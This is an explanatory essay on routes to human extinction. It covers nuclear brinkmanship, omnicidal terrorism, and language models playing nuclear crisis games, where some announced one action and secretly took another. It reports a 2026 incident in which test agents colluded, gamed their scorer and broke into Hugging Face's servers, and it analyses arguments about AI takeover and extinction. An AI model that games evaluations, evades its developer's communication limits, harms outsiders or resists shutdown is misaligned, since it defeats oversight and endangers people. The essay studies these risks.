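The record is consistent with a 1 percent annual risk of nuclear war, which would compound to about 63 percent over the next century. Bostrom notes that some scholars think the world avoided nuclear war during the Cold War only with a lot of luck.

Retaliation would deter an AI system only if it had something to lose. A system that no longer needed people and had copies of itself in safe places might have very little to lose.

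### When a losing side gambles with everyone's lives

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1 percent chance of ending all life, and ruling it out would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first.

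A leader who is losing a war has even more reason to take such a risk. Suppose he has a 10 percent chance of winning, and that a new weapon would raise it to 40 percent but carries a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Count victory as 1 and defeat as 0. If he thinks extinction no worse than defeat, using the weapon is worth

0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38,

compared with 0.1 for fighting on without it. He would hold back only if he thought extinction at least 5.6 times as bad as victory is good. Most people would put it far higher than that, but a ruler who expects to be hanged if he loses may not. An AI system that expects its overseers to shut it down could reason in the same way.

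Torres thinks states are unlikely to cause extinction on purpose because they generally want to survive, and usually fight to defend or expand their territory. But a state may misjudge how many weapons it can use without causing a nuclear winter. Experts have made large errors about nuclear weapons before, as in 1954, when American scientists expected a test explosion to yield 6 megatons (with a range of 4 to 8) and it yielded 15.

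In the taxonomy's story about states, leaders lose some of their opportunities to stop fighting. Leaders who want to look tough program their drones to attack whenever an enemy crosses a certain line. Each response crosses another line, and a leader who tries to reverse the process looks weak at home. Because their orders are automatic, the drones keep fighting even as the people they were meant to defend die, and no leader has to be willing to carry on to the end.

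### Companies with armies

Few organisations outside government could start a catastrophe on this scale today. According to *Who shapes global risk*, the power to influence events such as a nuclear war usually lies with very few groups. The taxonomy includes a scenario in which robotics companies join these groups once their machines can mine, manufacture and fight without outside help.

In the story, governments attack several of these companies. One company has secretly made a pathogen and a vaccine for its own staff. It releases the pathogen and tries to trade the vaccine for safety, but the bargaining fails and most humans die within months.

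The company behaves like a side in Fearon's bargaining model, except that it carries out its threat before negotiating. It does not want to end humanity, and its vaccinated employees would presumably survive. The story therefore better explains how a private army could cause mass killing than how it could cause extinction.

### People who want everyone dead

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He argues that a large enough population will include somebody willing to do almost anything, however cruel or self-defeating. He imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One person could not easily destroy civilization with such bombs, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city.

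If one person in ten million would kill everyone if they could, there are about 820 such people worldwide. If one person in 100,000 has the skill to make a suitable weapon, and skill is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both is about 0.008. If AI tools gave that skill to one person in 100, the expected number would be about eight. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people have the motive, so the calculation mainly shows how much the danger could grow without any change in what people want.

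Bostrom's argument is about the devastation of civilization, which he defines as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. This is much milder than extinction. Hundreds of separate attacks could cause this much damage and still leave billions of people alive.

Torres argues that anyone who tried to cause extinction on purpose would have to be both suicidal and omnicidal, wanting everyone else to die too. Torres knew of no notable group that had combined the two tendencies, though some individuals might. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to start an apocalyptic war but expected its own followers to survive. Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate, an American cult, killed themselves in 1997 but did not attack anyone else. Torres's later *Maniacs, Misanthropes,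 and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023) separates the aim of extinction from those of killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization and starting a global war. Many dangerous people and groups have only one of these as their ultimate goal.

RISE, a group in Chicago in the 1970s, wanted to destroy humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a small number of environmentally conscious revolutionaries, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*. If its plan had worked perfectly, almost everyone would have died, but humans would not have gone extinct.

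Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would want to exterminate humanity. They are more reassured about groups. An attack on this scale would be much harder for one person than for several, and the members of a group would usually have to share a belief that justified it. They find only a few candidates:

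- a belief that the world must be destroyed to make way for a better one
- a belief that nature would be better off without people
- a moral theory on which ending all human life is the best way to end suffering

They had not found any violent group that openly adopted the last of these.

In a 2023 article, Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. Of existing weapons, they think only engineered organisms could plausibly let terrorists do this alone. Terrorists could not get enough nuclear weapons of their own, so they would have to trick or provoke states into using theirs. A weaker group might instead sabotage something that protects everyone, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, but that would work only if an asteroid was already on its way. They also warn that advances in AI could make some of these attacks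 considerably easier.

A small group would also have trouble continuing an attack until no one was left. If its members died in the attack, they couldn't look for survivors, so the weapon would have to reach every isolated community without further help.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

To learn how AI systems might behave in control of nuclear weapons, researchers have asked language models to play the leaders of imaginary countries.

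In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several AI models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) summarises both studies in *AI Arms and Influence* and thinks such tests were too short or too simple for reputation and learning to matter.

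Payne ran a longer tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which their developers have all since replaced with stronger systems. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and notified only that model.

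The models often used nuclear weapons. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes target the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
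| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme.

GPT-5.2's behaviour fits the idea that a losing side will gamble. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate rose from zero without deadlines to 75 percent with them. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may have caused some of this change. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly. Opponents responded to nuclear threats and attacks by reducing their own level of violence only a quarter of the time.

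These results are decent evidence of the advice such models might give a government that described a crisis in similar terms, but much weaker evidence of what an AI system would do with real missiles. Nobody dies in a game, and the models may have treated it as a contest to win, as people do when they start a nuclear war in a board game. Payne also told them what sort of leader to play, including one who liked taking risks, and some scenarios included a warning that allies would desert if they backed down.

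The models' aims in the game were also limited. They fought over territory, status and survival, and GPT-5.2 described one of its attacks as "strictly limited to military targets". Their willingness to risk enormous numbers of deaths for an advantage is alarming, but it differs from wanting the other side's people dead.

A crisis game also leaves out the decisions that come before a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on a wider range of choices, including how to control nuclear weapons and whether they should spread to more countries.

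### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents harmed outsiders without permission. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Some looked for ways to cheat and found that they could communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to prevent this. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

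Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for Redwood Research and METR, another organisation that studies AI risk, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) puts the number of collaborating agents in the thousands. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it beforehand or check its claims.

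The agents wanted a passing score. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they got by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many understood that this was unethical and outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to get results that would help the others. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing soon took part. At least one refused and called the activity malicious in its reasoning, which a reader quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the report.

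The motives that Wijk and colleagues describe don't suggest that the agents aimed to kill anyone. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from what they published, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Within those limits, the incident is good evidence that agents will sometimes harm outsiders to get what they want, and can organise themselves to do it. This willingness to harm outsiders matters most in the taxonomy's first category, where people die because nobody with power cares enough about them. We can't tell from the incident whether the agents would have stopped if the attack had put lives at risk.

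### When AI does as it is told

Even if developers solve the alignment problem and AI systems do exactly what their controllers ask, those controllers may still want to kill people. Most of the taxonomy's story about states could happen with perfectly obedient drones, and the terrorists in its story about individuals rely on AI systems that help them.

Obedient machines would spare a ruler the reluctance that the Qianlong emperor met among his commanders. Suppose that a massacre needs 100 people to carry out an order, and that each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody refuses is

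0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003,

or about one in 38,000. People in real armies influence one another, so the true figure would be higher, but a leader still has to worry about refusals. If the 100 are copies of one obedient AI, nobody refuses. Kallenborn and Ackerman's main reassurance about terrorists becomes weaker for the same reason, since one person with enough AI helpers wouldn't need to find others who shared the same beliefs.

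The danger depends on how many people control AI systems that could kill everyone. If one person in ten million would be willing to use such a system that way, and a billion people each had one, about 100 of them would be willing. If only ten people had one, the chance that any of them would be willing would be about one in a million, assuming they resembled the general population. But the people who reach such positions may be unusually ruthless, and those ten would have enormous power over everyone else.

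Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that many more people have wanted to rule the world than to destroy it. They think Hitler or Stalin would very probably have tried to control the whole world, given the means. A ruler like that would need to keep some people alive to rule, but he might still use obedient machines to exterminate a group he hated.

Developers could train AI systems to refuse orders to commit mass killing, which would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers have provided. Terrorists who built their own system could leave this training out, and a government might demand a version without it. A system that can refuse its controller isn't fully obedient, so people would again have to rely partly on what the AI was disposed to do.

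## The argument from conflict to human extinction, premise by premise

The best-known arguments about AI takeover give similar reasons for expecting people to lose control, but they don't all conclude that everyone would die.

### Who concludes extinction and who stops at disempowerment

Bostrom's version, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), combines three claims. An extremely intelligent system can have almost any goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. And the first superintelligence may get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Human bodies contain useful material, and people depend on land and energy that such a system could use for something else. Bostrom infers that "the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

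The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a different conclusion in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He puts less weight than some writers on a sudden leap in capabilities or one actor coming to dominate the world. He gives each step in his argument a probability, assuming the earlier steps are true.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build very capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
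| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This continues until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5 percent, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. His argument ends with people permanently disempowered, and none of its steps is that they die out. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts his argument, also ends with permanent disempowerment. To estimate the chance of extinction, you have to multiply by the chance that AI systems in full control would then kill everyone. If that chance is 25 percent, Carlsmith's 5 percent becomes a little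 over 1 percent.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human will die. They expect training to give it strange goals, and they think hardly any such goal is best served by a world with living people in it. They also expect it to win any conflict, though they can't say how, just as you can be sure that a good chess program will beat you without knowing which moves it will play.

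Soares was less categorical in the comments on his earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*. He wrote that he was not arguing with high confidence against every small human future, such as one in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer, and that he hadn't thought much about these outcomes because he cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe. One reader objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. The reader argued that telling people they will almost certainly be killed, if that isn't true, is as wrong as a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone.

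### If an AI sets out to kill everyone

For an AI to cause human extinction deliberately after a conflict, six things have to be true:

1. Its goals conflict with what people want.
2. The two sides reach no settlement that lasts.
3. The AI side wins.
4. It would then rather have people dead than alive under its control.
5. It has a means of killing that can reach everyone.
6. It pursues the survivors until nobody is left.

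A conflict may need very little to start, because even a system with modest goals has a reason to resist people who want to correct it or switch it off. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were only trying to get a passing score.

Fearon's bargaining model gives good reason to expect humans and AI to reach a deal. Goldstein replies that rapid shifts in power would make promises hard to believe. But surrender is also a kind of settlement, so for the conflict to end in extinction, either people must refuse to surrender or the AI must gain too little from their surrender to accept it or stick to it.

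An AI that attacked while it still depended on people to run power stations would probably lose. One of Soares's readers adds that a weaker AI may well try and fail before an all-powerful one exists, which would give people a warning. They would have to act on it, though, and keep winning. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be

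1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The AI systems would not need to be united either. Another reader points out that colonial powers constantly fought one another during their conquests.

The step from winning a conflict to killing the losers has the least support. Most winners of past wars have not tried to exterminate the other side. Soares worries that survivors could build a rival superintelligence, but this is a reason to kill them only if guarding them would be harder or riskier than killing them. That is most likely when an AI is barely strong enough to win. Greenblatt notes that even then, an AI might spare people for a while to keep human allies.

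RAND's strongest candidates for a means of causing human extinction were greenhouse gases and engineered disease. Its doubts about them rest largely on people being free to notice an attack and resist it, and people might no longer have that freedom once an AI had won.

Finally, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that eliminating the survivors would take an additional mechanism. Whether an AI would go on to kill them depends on why it started killing. An AI that wanted to remove a threat, as the Qianlong emperor did, might stop once the survivors could no longer build computers, long before everyone was dead. It would continue if it wanted humans gone as an end in itself, or if searching for them took so little effort that even a tiny remaining risk justified it.

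If each of the six premises has a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true is about 0.26. At 0.9 each, it is about 0.53. Splitting an argument into many steps can make almost anything look unlikely, so it matters how the steps are related. For example, an AI that wanted every human dead as an end in itself would almost certainly look for survivors, so the sixth premise would hardly lower the overall probability.

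### If people die as a side effect

People could also die out without a war or a weapon. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an early essay in which Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, described this possibility. He thought it more probable that an AI wouldn't care much about people either way, and would wipe them out while pursuing another goal.

Extinction as a side effect requires AI systems to have full control, to expand their industry until the Earth is unfit for people, and to have too little motive to prevent the deaths. The requirement on the AI's goals is much weaker than for deliberate killing, since the AI only has to place too little value on people's survival. But the AI needs more power, because if people can still defend their farmland, the expansion has to stop at its edge.

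People may fight to keep full control, or they might hand it over gradually. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are handing over more and more power as AI automates the economy.

Some AI systems may not want to expand quickly, or may dislike change. Greenblatt replies that if several systems share power, expansion will happen even if only some of them want it, unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them.

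The hardest part to establish is that AI systems would have too little motive to spare people. A patient AI would probably lose so little by sparing them that even a weak motive could be enough. Soares doubts that developers could give an AI even slight concern for people that lasts. But in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* he acknowledges that his case about an indifferent AI does not by itself show that everyone will probably die. That conclusion also requires that the AI probably won't care about people at all.

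### Greenblatt's estimate

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction given an AI takeover at about 25 percent, and expects about 50 percent of the people alive at the time of the takeover to die. An expected 50 percent could mean that half of humanity is certain to die, or that there is a one-in-two chance that everyone dies. Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes", so they are more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for their exact figures.

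| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the 15% |
| A wish to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not kill everyone | 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

For industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85 percent chance that the AI systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the systems are impatient or competing. That gives

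0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.

He also thinks there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that the systems care a lot about people, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15. The result is then about 72 percent, which he raises slightly because some systems might not expand quickly. This leaves roughly a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including what he guesses is a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

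A wish to kill people contributes much less. Humans feature heavily in an AI's training, so it might develop preferences about them. But Greenblatt thinks most systems, on reflection, would want something less specific than a particular fate for the people now alive.

Adding the three chances of extinction gives 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. Simple addition counts some cases twice, because more than one cause could be present. If the causes were independent, the chance that at least one of them killed everyone would be

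1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22.

This difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

For expected deaths, Greenblatt combines the 25 percent of cases in which everyone dies with the other 75 percent, in which he expects about 35 percent of people to die:

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51.

He doesn't show where the 35 percent comes from, but his other figures roughly support it. When expansion does not kill everyone, it kills about 16 percent of people on average. The takeover kills about 21 percent, once its own cases of extinction are removed. A person who faced both risks independently would die with probability

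1 − (0.84 × 0.79) ≈ 0.34.

His arithmetic is therefore consistent, but his definition of extinction is unusual. He counts it only if every human dies within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will into someone extremely different, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, humanity would not be extinct while such people were alive, but it would be extinct if an AI let the population dwindle to nothing over 400 years, which he would not count.

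Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In a comment on Soares's post, he first gave a 50 percent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 percent of people after taking over, and a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone if it did so, which makes the chance of extinction after a takeover 33 percent. He later edited the comment to say that 20 percent might be closer for killing more than 99 percent. He doesn't think such differences should change what anyone does, because a takeover would be terrible even if most people survived.

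The most important input is his 85 percent chance of a motive to spare people. The sceptical reader of his notes allows 10 to 15 percent at most. That includes about 1 percent for a suitable preference left over from training and another 1 percent for an indirect bargain with humans in parallel worlds where alignment succeeded. Most of the rest is for trade with aliens who would be sad to see humans gone. The reader thinks few aliens would be kind in that way, since a trillion other happy beings might satisfy them just as well.

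Greenblatt expects everyone to die if the AI systems have no such motive, so with the reader's figure his method would put the chance of extinction at roughly 85 to 90 percent, perhaps slightly less to allow for systems that don't expand. Two people who agree on every other part of the argument can still give answers as far apart as 25 and 85 percent, and nobody knows how to measure the number they disagree about.

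### Whether an AI would kill only some people

In a reply to Greenblatt, Levin expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He thinks people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight desperately, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. In that case, a conflict that began as a side effect would become deliberate.

He also thinks that defences tend to work until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they have too many patients, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until the army is beaten. He compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would carefully work out what it would lose by sparing people, since today's systems often misbehave erratically.

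Levin gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people and an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent. The remaining 29 percent covers extinction and cases where a tiny number of people survive in something like a zoo. He says this implies that about 89 percent of people would die, on average, if AI took over.

That figure follows if takeover happens only in the 37 percent of cases with more deaths, and if the cases in the middle kill half of humanity on average:

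(29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89.

This excludes takeovers in which hardly anyone dies. If 13 of the 63 points were such takeovers, the average would fall to 33 ÷ 50, or 66 percent. Levin's high figure therefore depends on assuming that AI systems would almost never take control without mass killing, which is a large part of his disagreement with Greenblatt.

His point about resistance is strong if the AI systems are still vulnerable, because people would resist as the planet heated up. It is weaker if the systems hold all the power, since they could then contain a revolt without killing everyone. The comparison with airliners is weaker still, because a crash hits everyone on the plane at once, whereas people live all over the world. Even the Herero and the Moriori had survivors, though their attackers were human and had far less power than a superintelligence might have.

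### Why surveys of AI researchers can't settle it

Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates are rough guesses by two people. The latest large survey of researchers, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general question about the worst outcomes was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the average was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

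These estimates cover severe disempowerment as well as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the wording from the 2023 round, in which respondents were asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes the rounds as very similar, and Portfolio confirms that the latest question covers both outcomes.

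Suppose two researchers each answer 10 percent. One thinks there is a 1 percent chance that everyone dies and a 9 percent chance that people live on without power. The other thinks the reverse. The survey records the same answer for both, even though one considers extinction nine times as likely as the other does. Multiplying the median by Greenblatt's 25 percent would give 2.5 percent for extinction, but that assumes every respondent was thinking of an AI takeover and would agree with Greenblatt about what would follow one.

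Small changes in a question can also change the answers a lot. In the latest survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts instead asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. In the 2022 survey, the median risk was 5 percent for AI in general and 10 percent for people failing to control AI, even though the first risk includes the second. This may be because different people answered the two questions.

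The respondents also disagree widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of them gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Only about 10 percent of those invited replied. All had published at one of six leading academic venues, so the sample probably includes too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced systems.

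Asking language models does not help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to nearly the same question. Their median was also 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among researchers. But the models have probably learned from much of the same writing about AI risk, including reports of earlier surveys, so their answers are far from independent. Like the earlier question, this one also combines extinction with disempowerment.

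Individual estimates can be just as ambiguous. People often call their estimate "p(doom)", the probability of doom. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes Wikipedia's list of p(doom) values as estimates of human extinction, but the definition it quotes from Wikipedia covers any "existentially catastrophic" outcome. The list includes 50 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who left Google to speak freely about AI risk, and the number alone doesn't show how much of that risk is extinction. By contrast, the Los Angeles Times reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, sees a greater than 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade.

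Even a clear estimate of extinction risk doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Someone who thinks AI takeover is 20 percent likely, with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if it happens, puts the risk of extinction through takeover at 10 percent. So does someone who thinks takeover is 90 percent likely but has only a one in nine chance of killing everyone. To distinguish these two people, a survey would need separate questions about takeover and about what the AI systems would do afterwards.
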